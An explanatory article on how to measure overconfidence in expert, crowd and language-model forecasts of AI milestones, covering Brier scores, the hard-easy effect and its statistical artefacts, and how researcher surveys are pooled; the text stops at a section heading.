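# Overconfidence on hard questions in expert and model forecasts of AI progress

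## Forecasts of AI and how their confidence is scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence are estimates of when AI systems will gain particular abilities and how much good or harm will follow. AI researchers make them, and so do professional forecasters, hobbyists and, in the last few years, language models. Some forecasts are for the end of this year and others are for the end of the century.

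Forecasters can be wrong about AI without being overconfident. Someone who gave a 30% chance to a breakthrough that then happened thought it unlikely, but may have been exactly as confident as the evidence justified. Still, forecasts about AI may be overconfident, because psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), and staff at the forecasting platform Metaculus suspect that questions about AI are inherently harder than many others. Checking this requires comparing how confident forecasters were with how often they were right.

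### Who makes the forecasts, and in what form

The most quoted dates come from surveys of researchers. The longest-running series, which includes AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round, in which each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Half the respondents were given the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half were given the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The survey's best-known result, a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines outperform humans at every task, is therefore the point where an averaged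 curve reaches 50%, and it's possible that no respondent named that year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The respondents know the technology but were not selected for forecasting skill. Grace, in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, calls the forecasts rough estimates but argues for collecting them because policy decisions already rest on unstated guesses about the future.

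Tournaments and panels put a fixed list of questions to a chosen group, and the organisers can score the answers once the questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. (The word promises less than it seems to. It refers to the top level of human forecasters, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns against reading it as "prophet".) The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026 that used every form of question:

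- A probability: will more than half of the panel agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work? The median expert gave 80%.
- A date with a range: if so, when? The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.
- A quantity: how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, will an AI model complete with 80% success by the end of 2026? The median expert gave 3.4 hours.

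Because the date is conditional, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. The figure is approximate because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.

Anyone can sign up and forecast on open platforms. Metaculus has thousands of active users and publishes a time-weighted median of their forecasts, along with a second version that gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result further from 50%. Users answer some questions with a single probability and others with a probability distribution. To forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, for example, they draw a curve over the possible dates. On newer questions of this type, they can also assign some probability to dates beyond either end of the range. Prediction markets such as Manifold use bets instead, and the price serves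 as the probability. Starting in May 2023, Manifold's users bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

LLM forecasters are language models, often with search tools and added code, that produce probabilities for future events. Researchers usually ask them for a single number. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gave the model a question, its resolution criteria and some news articles, and told it to act as a superforecaster and minimise its Brier score (explained below). Researchers can wait for the questions to resolve, but more often they backtest, which means restricting the model to what was known at some past date and asking it questions that have resolved since. Backtests can leak information about the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka,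 Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being graded in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. To check this, an examiner sorts past forecasts into bins by probability (near 10%, near 20%, and so on) and counts how many in each bin came true. A forecaster is overconfident if they state more certainty than their record supports.

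Calibration alone is a weak test of skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks less calibrated, since 20% of the 10% forecasts come true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do. But the second set of forecasts is more useful for predicting the next Pope because it shows discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

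The Brier score measures both. The score for one forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. These scores are averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the conclave example, the uniform forecaster scores 0.0099 and the discerning one 0.0085, so the Brier score sensibly ranks the discerning forecaster as better.

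Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten AI milestones, and six of them arrive on time. Each of the six adds a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the four failures adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.30 and the average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by giving each milestone 50%. If the forecaster had said 60% each time, the six would have added 0.16 each and the four 0.36 each, for an average of 0.24. The two averages differ by 0.09, the square of the gap between the 90% forecast and the 60% that happened.

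This holds generally. For any group of forecasts that share a probability p, of which a fraction f came true, the average Brier score is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is the squared calibration error, which better-judged confidence could have removed. The second term remains even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. It falls only when the forecaster discriminates, splitting the group into milestones that are more likely and less likely to arrive. If a second forecaster gives 80% to five of the same ten milestones, of which four arrive, and 40% to the other five, of which two arrive, both groups are perfectly calibrated and the average score is 0.20. The forecaster who gave 60% to all ten was also perfectly calibrated but scored 0.24.

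A bad Brier score does not prove overconfidence. If a question is a toss-up given everything anyone could know, the best possible forecaster expects to score 0.25 on it. Metaculus staff made this point in reply to critics who had called the Metaculus record on AI "near chance". The community scored 0.207 on yes-or-no AI questions, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a worse score on any question whose true probability lay between 30% and 70%. Forecasters will score poorly on hard questions whether they were overconfident or only uninformed, so one has to look at the calibration term separately.

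Average scores also hide skill at forecasting rare events, which include most of the AI risks people worry about. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the even-odds questions averages about 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events but moderate skill on the even-odds questions (scoring 0.15 instead of 0.25) gets a better average of about 0.1, since lower scores are better.

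Coverage is the equivalent of calibration for ranges. It is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so about 45 out of fifty such intervals should contain the true value. If only 30 do, coverage is 60% and the ranges were too narrow. The 10% and 90% years in the researcher survey make an 80% interval, while the panel's 2039 to 2065 is a 50% interval, so half of all such intervals should miss. Coverage has the same weakness as calibration, because a forecaster can achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful. Metaculus therefore also scores the whole curve, using the continuous ranked probability score. This score treats a date forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (by 2030? by 2031?) and averages their Brier scores.

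Forecasts of dates are also difficult to score. A forecast range is shown to be too late as soon as the milestone arrives before the range begins, but it can't be shown to be too early until it has ended without the milestone. Any count today of wrong forecasts will therefore overrepresent milestones that arrived earlier than forecast.

### Three complaints that share a word

People use "overconfident" to describe a probability too far from 50%, but also an arrogant tone, unwillingness to change one's mind, departure from expert opinion or the base rate, and forecasting freely in a field where one's record is poor. Often it means only that the speaker would have given a different number. For example, someone who puts a 50% chance on artificial general intelligence by 2030 may be told that this is wildly overconfident and that the right figure is 10%, even though 10% is the more extreme probability.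 The critic may be right that 50% is too high, but that objection doesn't concern how sure the forecaster is.

Three of the complaints matter for the record on AI, and each calls for a different repair.

Probabilities can be too extreme, as with the ten milestones at 90%, and the remedy is to move them towards 50% or a base rate. Forecasters can also have an incentive to give extreme probabilities. Suppose that ten questions about next year's AI benchmarks all depend on whether one new training method works, and that it has a 50% chance of working. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that the method works, answers 0% or 100% to every question, and gets either a perfect score of 0 or the worst possible score of 1. The gambler's average score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but half the time the gambler ranks first. Paleka and colleagues make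 this argument using a presidential election instead of a training method, and warn that the best-ranked LLM forecaster on a benchmark may rank first because it is systematically overconfident.

Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow. Estimates of the yearly improvement in AI algorithms illustrate the problem. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares a range from the research group Epoch with one from superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Epoch's 80% range works out to a 2.2-fold to 5.6-fold improvement each year. The superforecasters' range, built from their 5th and 95th percentiles, works out to 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold. The ranges do not overlap, but they could in principle both be right, because the tournament question was about image classification and Epoch's figure also covers language. If they describe the same quantity,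 at least one range misses the true value, and the size of the disagreement justified wider ranges.

A forecast's median can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. A survey asked forecasters what the best score would be at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed the median answer by the end of 2024, with a score of 24%. The median was too low, but whether the forecasters were also too sure depends on the ranges they gave around it. A forecaster whose 90% interval reached up to 60% was badly centred but not overprecise. When such errors fall mostly on one side, they are a directional bias, and shifting the forecasts corrects it. Widening the forecasts would improve coverage but leave the median unchanged.

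Coverage alone cannot distinguish ranges that are too narrow from ranges that are the right width but in the wrong place, because outcomes fall outside both. The direction of the misses helps tell them apart, because narrow ranges around a sound median miss on both sides, while displaced ranges miss mostly on one.

### Why one missed forecast proves little

Suppose a forecaster gave an AI milestone a 5% chance of happening this year, and it happened. The forecast's Brier score is 0.95², or about 0.90, and it will look foolish in retrospect. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent forecasts at 5% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them come true.

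The miss is still some evidence of overconfidence. If an overconfident forecaster's "5%" events really happen 20% of the time, a miss is four times as likely from that forecaster as from a calibrated one. But the other nineteen events forecast at 5% did not happen. The probability that exactly one event in twenty happens is about 38% under good calibration and about 6% under the overconfident alternative, so the full record favours good calibration by more than six to one. Critics who look for bad forecasts seldom count the forecasts around them, so they can take a miss as evidence of overconfidence when the full record supports good calibration.

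Twenty is also an optimistic count for AI, because one unexpected advance can settle many questions at once, as with the gambler's training method. Twenty misses may then reflect a single surprise. Even when the questions are independent, there are few of them. Metaculus had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI, which had drawn more than 10,000 individual forecasts. Its staff simulated how a perfectly calibrated community would have scored on those questions, and in nearly a quarter of the simulations it scored worse than the real community. They concluded that they could not say whether the community's forecasts were well or badly calibrated.

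## The hard-easy effect and the statistical artefact behind it

Most of the evidence for the hard-easy effect comes from quizzes. A volunteer reads a question with two possible answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?), picks one and states the probability that the pick is right. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, since anyone who thinks their answer is less than 50% likely to be right should switch to the other one. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers, and a negative result means underconfidence.

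Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1977. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have disagreed about how much of the effect comes from people's mistakes and how much from the way researchers sort the answers. Anyone who looks for the effect in AI forecasts also has to sort the forecasts, and can accidentally produce the effect by doing so.

### The 1977 experiments

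*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) is an early account of the experiments. Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, volunteers judged whether small drawings were by European or Asian children, and got 53% right. In the other, they studied stock market charts and predicted whether each share would be higher or lower three weeks later, and got 47% right, slightly worse than chance. In both tasks, their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

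A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. Two groups studied ten samples of handwriting and then judged whether each of ten more came from a European or an American. The group that saw the correct labels while studying got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group that saw no labels, which got 51% right.

The hard-easy effect was clearest when fifty psychology graduate students answered general-knowledge questions. The researchers ranked the students by how many questions they got right, and the questions by how many students got them right. The weaker students answered 85% of the easy questions correctly, with an average confidence of 82%. The stronger students answered 69% of the hard questions correctly, with an average confidence of 71%. Confidence was close to accuracy in both cases, but the stronger students were substantially underconfident on the easy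 questions and the weaker students substantially overconfident on the hard ones.

The volunteers were generally less confident on harder tests. Across sixteen experiments and sub-experiments, average confidence and the percentage of correct answers had a correlation of 0.91. But the percentage correct ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence varied less than half as much as accuracy, so it was too high on the hardest tests and too low on the easiest.

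In one experiment, psychology students answered fifty questions about psychology and fifty about other subjects. The two sets were equally hard for them, with 76% of answers correct on each, and they were no better calibrated on psychology. This is only one experiment with students, but it gives some reason to doubt that AI researchers judge their own uncertainty well just because they know the subject.

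Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that they had created the effect by splitting one long test into hard and easy parts. They took questions that earlier volunteers had found hard or easy, made two separate fifty-question tests, and gave the hard one to 48 new people and the easy one to 45. The results were essentially the same, and they concluded that the effect was not an artefact of their analysis. Their check rules out some artefacts but not the one that matters most for forecasting, because the researchers had still picked the hard questions based on how badly other people did on them.

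The result in the same review that is closest to forecasting fits the pattern badly. Fischhoff and a colleague asked 150 Israeli university students for the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as a meeting with Mao. The students were not foreign-policy experts and had no practice with probabilities, yet they were remarkably well calibrated except in their forecasts of 0%, 70% and 100%. This is weak evidence, because the 1,921 probabilities concerned only fifteen events, which all depended on the same few people.

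### Questions that catch people out

Some questions mislead almost everyone. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and warned that nobody can look well calibrated on a test with too many such questions. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) built a theory of overconfidence on this point.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people answer general-knowledge questions using clues that usually work. Asked which of two German cities is larger, someone might recall that only one has a football team in the top division. In what was then West Germany, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. Someone who always trusts the clue and states 91% confidence will be perfectly calibrated across all the pairs to which it applies. But quiz writers don't choose pairs at random. They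 like to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, and don't bother to ask about Berlin and Rome. The clue then fails more often than in ordinary life, while people's confidence in it stays the same. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine expert who knows as much about wine as ever but makes more mistakes because a friend keeps pouring untypical bottles.

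To test the theory, they listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They got 52.9% of these right with an average confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the randomly drawn cities, they got 71.7% right with an average confidence of 70.8%, so they were not overconfident. The 300 pairs provide less evidence than 300 independent questions would, because they reuse the same 25 cities, but a second experiment with 21 newly drawn cities gave similar results.

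The students seemed to know that quizzes are tricky. Although they had been much too sure of their individual answers, their estimates of how many of the last fifty general-knowledge questions they had got right were off by only about one on average. On the city pairs, which were not meant to be tricky, they guessed about nine too few. Warning half of the students that people tend to be overconfident had no effect on their confidence in individual answers.

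Other psychologists, including Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, objected that the city questions were easier. If overconfidence shrinks on easier questions anyway, the experiment had only found the hard-easy effect again. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tried to settle this by collecting the results of many experiments. In 95 sets of results, the questions had been picked in some unspecified way. In another 35, they were a random sample from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore 9 points on the picked questions and about 1 point on the random ones.

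They then compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points on questions researchers had picked and 5 on questions they had drawn at random. Both sides were therefore partly right, because the choice of questions matters even when difficulty is equal, but people were still somewhat overconfident on hard questions that nobody had picked to mislead them. The random samples also showed a hard-easy effect, which trick questions cannot explain. The trend line through them runs from about 12 points of overconfidence where half the answers are right to about 14 points of underconfidence where all of them are.

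### Noise in the answers and noise in the scores

Random error in people's judgements can explain much of the hard-easy effect. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) addresses a contradiction in earlier research. Researchers who started with events of known probability and then looked at people's estimates mostly found underconfidence, while those who started with the estimates and then checked how often they were right mostly found overconfidence. If the estimates contain random error, the same set of estimates can produce both findings.

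Suppose a volunteer taking a two-choice quiz knows half the answers, guesses the rest, and can tell which are which. The volunteer means to write 100% confidence for the known answers and 50% for the guesses, but half the time writes a number 10 points away. Because the scale runs from 50% to 100%, errors on the known answers can only lower the number, and errors on the guesses can only raise it. Average confidence is therefore 95% on the known answers, all of which are correct, and 55% on the guesses, half of which are correct. The volunteer judged every question correctly but appears 5 points underconfident on the easy questions and 5 points overconfident on the hard ones.

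Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of such slips from almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory. They calculated that slips alone would produce about 6 points of overconfidence when people answer half the questions correctly, and about 6 points of underconfidence when they answer all of them correctly. They add that the problem is worse on a scale from 0% to 100%, which AI forecasters use, because slips near the ends of that scale have an effect indistinguishable from overconfidence.

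Luck also affects scores. Juslin and colleagues give an example with four groups of answers. People are 75% confident in each group, and in the long run they would get 75% of such questions right. But because of which questions happened to come up, they score 80% in two of the groups and 70% in the other two. A researcher who measures difficulty by score will find 5 points of underconfidence on the "easy" groups and 5 points of overconfidence on the "hard" ones, even though people's confidence matches their long-run accuracy in every group. The bad luck that lowered the scores in the "hard" groups made the questions look harder and the people look overconfident.

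When a researcher uses the same score both to rank people and to measure their error, the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls it double dipping. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the claim that people who do badly on a test don't realise how badly they did because they lack the skill it measures. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, repeated the work and found no sign that any of the skills they examined explained the errors. Regression to the mean and a general habit of rating oneself above average were enough to explain them.

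To avoid double dipping, a researcher can split the questions into two sets, using one to measure how hard a subject is and the other to measure overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues did this with 17 sets of results from random samples of questions. Before any correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each one-point rise in accuracy. Splitting the questions reduced this to 0.42, and also allowing for errors in using the confidence scale reduced it to 0.20, which is not statistically different from zero. They concluded that the true effect is modest. However, their 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.47 to a rise of 0.07, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one about three-quarters as large as the original. They also concede that combining corrections may compound errors.

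Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence as random error are using "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn how the mind works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to use the forecasts. If events given a 90% probability happen 80% of the time, the forecasts need the same discount whether the cause is bias or random error. Noise in the stated probabilities is therefore a problem for users even when it isn't evidence of bias, but luck in the scores doesn't reflect any fault in the forecasts.

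### Not knowing how well one did

People can also misjudge how they did on a test for good reasons. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Before seeing a quiz, the students expected to score 5.36 on average. After taking it, but before learning the answers, they estimated their score. On average, they scored 8.86 and estimated 8.64 on the easy quizzes, scored 5.92 and estimated 5.93 on the medium ones, and scored 0.71 and estimated 1.50 on the hard ones.

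Moore and Healy explain this with a simple model. After a quiz, a student has an expectation from beforehand and a rough impression of how it went. The sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression.

The weight w is larger when the impression is less reliable. With normal distributions, w is the impression's error variance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the prior. On a hard quiz the impression is lower than the expectation, so the estimate ends up above the true score, and on an easy quiz it ends up below. The students' averages imply a w of about 0.17 on the hard quizzes and 0.06 on the easy ones. This difference is plausible because people usually know when they have answered an easy question correctly.

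A student who reasons this way makes the best estimate available, and the researcher sees an error only because they have the answer sheet. Moore and Healy don't believe that people follow the formula exactly, but their prediction requires only that people's estimates fall between what they expected and what they experienced. The students did not steadily improve over the eighteen quizzes, even with full feedback after each one.

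The model does not cover overprecision. The students also gave a probability to every possible score, and the ranges they gave about a 90% chance contained the actual score only 73% of the time. These ranges were too narrow on easy, medium and hard quizzes, so the hard-easy effect isn't the cause. An explanation of one may not explain the other.

### Difficulty known afterwards and difficulty known in advance

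The hard-easy effect can appear as a statistical artefact even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose a set of questions is half easy and half hard, and a forecaster gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. The forecaster can't tell which are which, so gives 75% confidence to every answer. Overall, 75% of the answers are correct, which matches the stated confidence. But splitting the questions by difficulty shows that confidence is 15 points too high on the hard half and 15 points too low on the easy half.

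A biased coin is a starker example. If a coin is known to land heads 80% of the time, the best forecast for every toss is an 80% chance of heads. If we label tosses "easy" when a bet on heads was right and "hard" when it was wrong, the forecaster was 20 points underconfident on every easy toss and 80 points overconfident on every hard one. No forecaster could have done better, because nothing distinguished the two kinds of toss until the coin had landed.

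Gigerenzer and colleagues got the same result with real answers. The students had been well calibrated on the city pairs overall. The researchers picked fifty of those pairs that students had got wrong as often as the general-knowledge questions. Judged on their original answers to those fifty, the students looked about as overconfident as they had on the general-knowledge questions.

Sorting questions by how many people got them wrong makes forecasters look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, whether or not anyone made an error of judgement. Difficulty can also be judged in advance, from signs such as a long horizon or the lack of any precedent. If forecasters are overconfident on questions with such signs, they made an error they could have corrected.

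The artefact is likely to be worse in forecasting than in trivia. If most students get a trivia question wrong, the next group will probably find it hard too. In forecasting, everyone who answers a question shares one outcome. If a hundred forecasters each give 80% to an event and it fails to happen, all hundred were on the wrong side and the question looks impossibly hard, though it may have been an ordinary question on which the less likely thing happened. Finding that forecasters were overconfident about the AI milestones that surprised everybody is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, because those milestones were selected by their outcomes.

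### Is it a fault not to notice that a question is hard?

One could still fault the forecaster who said 75% throughout, because half of the questions were much harder than the rest and a good forecaster ought to have noticed.

This is partly right. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.1875. Someone who knew which questions were which, and gave 90% to the easy ones and 60% to the hard ones, would have averaged 0.165. The forecaster therefore scored worse because of poor discrimination between easy and hard questions. Calling this overconfidence suggests the wrong fix, because lowering every forecast would correct the hard half but double the calibration error on the easy half and make the total score worse.

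The failure was the forecaster's fault only if the forecaster could have known better. That was impossible with the coin, but the volunteers who saw the stock charts could tell what kind of task it was before they answered, and three-week movements in share prices are well known to be difficult to predict. Yet average confidence did not fall below 65% in any of the sixteen experiments and sub-experiments, while accuracy on the charts was 47%. That is a gap of at least 18 points, three times what Juslin and colleagues attribute to slips in using the confidence scale. The charts are therefore better evidence of a correctable error than the general-knowledge questions that gave the effect its name.

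Most real cases fall between the coin and the charts, with signs of difficulty that are informative but unreliable. Suppose that the 75% forecaster's questions come labelled "hard" or "easy", and the label is right four times in five. Of the questions labelled hard, 80% are hard, so 66% of the answers are correct (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%). Of those labelled easy, 84% are correct. The forecaster could have used the label to correct an error of 9 points in each group, whereas sorting by true difficulty shows an error of 15 points. The table shows the results of sorting the same forecasts in four ways.

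| Questions sorted by | Correct in the "hard" group | Correct in the "easy" group | Apparent error of the 75% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label unrelated to difficulty | 75% | 75% | none |
| A label that is right four times in five | 66% | 84% | 9 points too high, 9 too low |
| True difficulty | 60% | 90% | 15 points too high, 15 too low |
| Whether the answer turned out right | 0% | 100% | 75 points too high, 25 too low |

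The correctable part of overconfidence on hard questions can be measured only if the questions were already labelled as hard when the forecasts were made. Labelling them afterwards usually makes the gap between confidence and accuracy larger, and anyone who adjusts future forecasts by that larger gap will overcorrect.

This also suggests a way to settle arguments about particular cases. Someone who knows only what the forecasters knew could sort the questions into hard and easy without seeing the outcomes. If the forecasters were overconfident on the questions marked hard, they missed difficulty that was visible at the time. If their overconfidence was the same on both sets, the difficulty was probably visible only in hindsight, or at least the person sorting the questions could not see it.

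### What a fair test on AI questions needs

The first requirement is a measure of difficulty that is fixed beforehand. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built a test that meets it almost perfectly. They call it LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age which that person has already reached, and asks for a guess at the age of death, along with the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Guessing to within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80 is plainly easy, and guessing to within one year from the person's sex alone is plainly hard. Official US life tables supply the true probabilities, so luck in the outcomes plays no part. (The language models that took the test still showed a hard-easy effect, although Michael and colleagues themselves favour regression to the mean as the general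 explanation.)

There are no life tables for AI, and nobody knows the true probability that a given milestone will arrive by 2030. Researchers can't judge a question's difficulty from its own outcome, but they can record some signs of difficulty when the question opens. The simplest is the horizon, since they can ask about the same milestone one, three and ten years ahead. Another is whether a benchmark has a long history of scores or none. They can also borrow the split used to avoid double dipping, with one batch of resolved questions to find out which kinds are hard and a different batch to measure confidence.

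Second, there have to be enough independent questions, and this is where forecasts of AI progress are weakest. Suppose forecasters give 75% to a set of hard questions and only 60% come true. An 80% chance of detecting that 15-point gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 70 independent hard questions, and a 5-point gap requires about 600. The 64 resolved Metaculus questions on AI would be too few even if all were hard.

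Those 64 questions are also unlikely to be independent. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, and for questions they regard as interchangeable, they should expect it only if they also think the events are independent. Most forecasters of AI progress lack that feedback, because they answer many questions long before any of them resolve. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of even 0.1, 64 questions would provide only about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more forecasters does not help, since they would all be forecasting the same few events.

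Finally, the hard questions must not be chosen because they surprised people, as the ones that critics and journalists remember tend to be. Even a platform's full archive is a selection, because people write questions about things they find interesting or doubtful, and the usual clues may fail in these cases. The solution, as with the German cities, is to define the population first and then draw from it at random. For instance, one could take every benchmark on a public list on a given day, sample fifty, and ask whether the best score on each will pass a set threshold within a year. Some of these questions would be dull, like asking whether Berlin is farther north than Rome, but leaving them out will make forecasters look more overconfident than they are.

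## Expert surveys: the dates researchers give for AI milestones

The AI Impacts surveys of researchers meet some of these requirements. In 2016 the team asked when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The team repeated the questions almost word for word in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, so it had chosen the tasks before anyone knew which ones would surprise people.

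Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks (four in 2023), too few to score anyone individually. Only the pooled forecasts can be scored, and the pooling method affects how confident they look.

### From three answers to one curve

A respondent might give a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fits a gamma distribution to these points, a curve that starts at zero and has a long tail towards later dates. It has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two of the points but usually misses the third. Adamczewski found that some of the misses were very large. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, multiplying the stated odds by 777. But when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast barely changed.

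How the team pools the respondents' curves matters much more. It takes the mean of the probabilities they give for each year. Suppose nine respondents give a milestone a 1% chance by 2040 and a tenth gives it 91%. The mean is 10% and the median is 1%. In later years, a few respondents who still give low probabilities keep the mean below the median. A curve of means therefore rises earlier and levels off later than a curve of medians, which makes the forecast look less confident.

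This makes a wide pooled curve ambiguous. The respondents may all be unsure, or they may each be sure of a different date. There was certainly a lot of disagreement in 2023. Adamczewski combined the answers about automating all tasks with those about automating all occupations, and found that a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 while another quarter gave more than 60%. The same survey can produce very different ranges, depending on the question and the method:

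| Pooled forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 80% chance by | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2110 | 79 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2843 | 792 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2103 | 55 |

The bottom row is Adamczewski's preferred forecast. It has the narrowest range of the three, even though it combines two questions that people answered very differently. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether one pools probabilities or years, and he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

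He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. It fails on the raw data because a single answer of 0% or 100% can determine the whole result, and many respondents gave such answers. He had to cap the extreme answers before using it, and with caps at 10% and 90% the result roughly matched the ordinary mean. Taking the ordinary mean therefore already greatly reduces the confidence respondents expressed, so a well-calibrated pooled forecast wouldn't show that the respondents themselves were well calibrated.

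### What the wording does to the dates

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents asked for years gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. The pooled forecast reaches a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people in 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, but they point out some differences between the questions. People asked about all occupations first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and only those asked about all tasks were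 told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests a simpler reason, that many respondents had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms, may never have thought about the question in these terms, and made up an answer on the spot. Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at seven papers that cited either result, and six gave only that date.

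The answers also allow a check for overprecision that doesn't depend on any milestone arriving. Well-calibrated forecasters can disagree, but only so far. Their errors should on average be about as large as their ranges imply, and since there is only one true date, people whose central dates are far apart can't all be close to it. Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 answers makes the comparison possible for respondents who supplied years:

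- For all tasks, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, a range of 45 years. The middle 70% of respondents put the 50% point between 7 and 50 years away, a spread of 43 years.
- For all occupations, the median answers were 40 and 100 years, a range of 60 years. The middle 70% put the 50% point between 20 and 200 years away, a spread of 180 years.

Respondents' disagreement about tasks is about as large as their ranges can account for. Their disagreement about occupations is four times larger, but their ranges are only a third wider, so many of those ranges must be too narrow, whenever full automation arrives. The comparison is rough because the medians come from separate answers and respondents may have disagreed partly about what the question meant. Still, respondents were more overprecise about the milestone they expected later, and they could see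 at the time that its longer horizon was a sign of difficulty.

### The 2016 dates, scored in 2023

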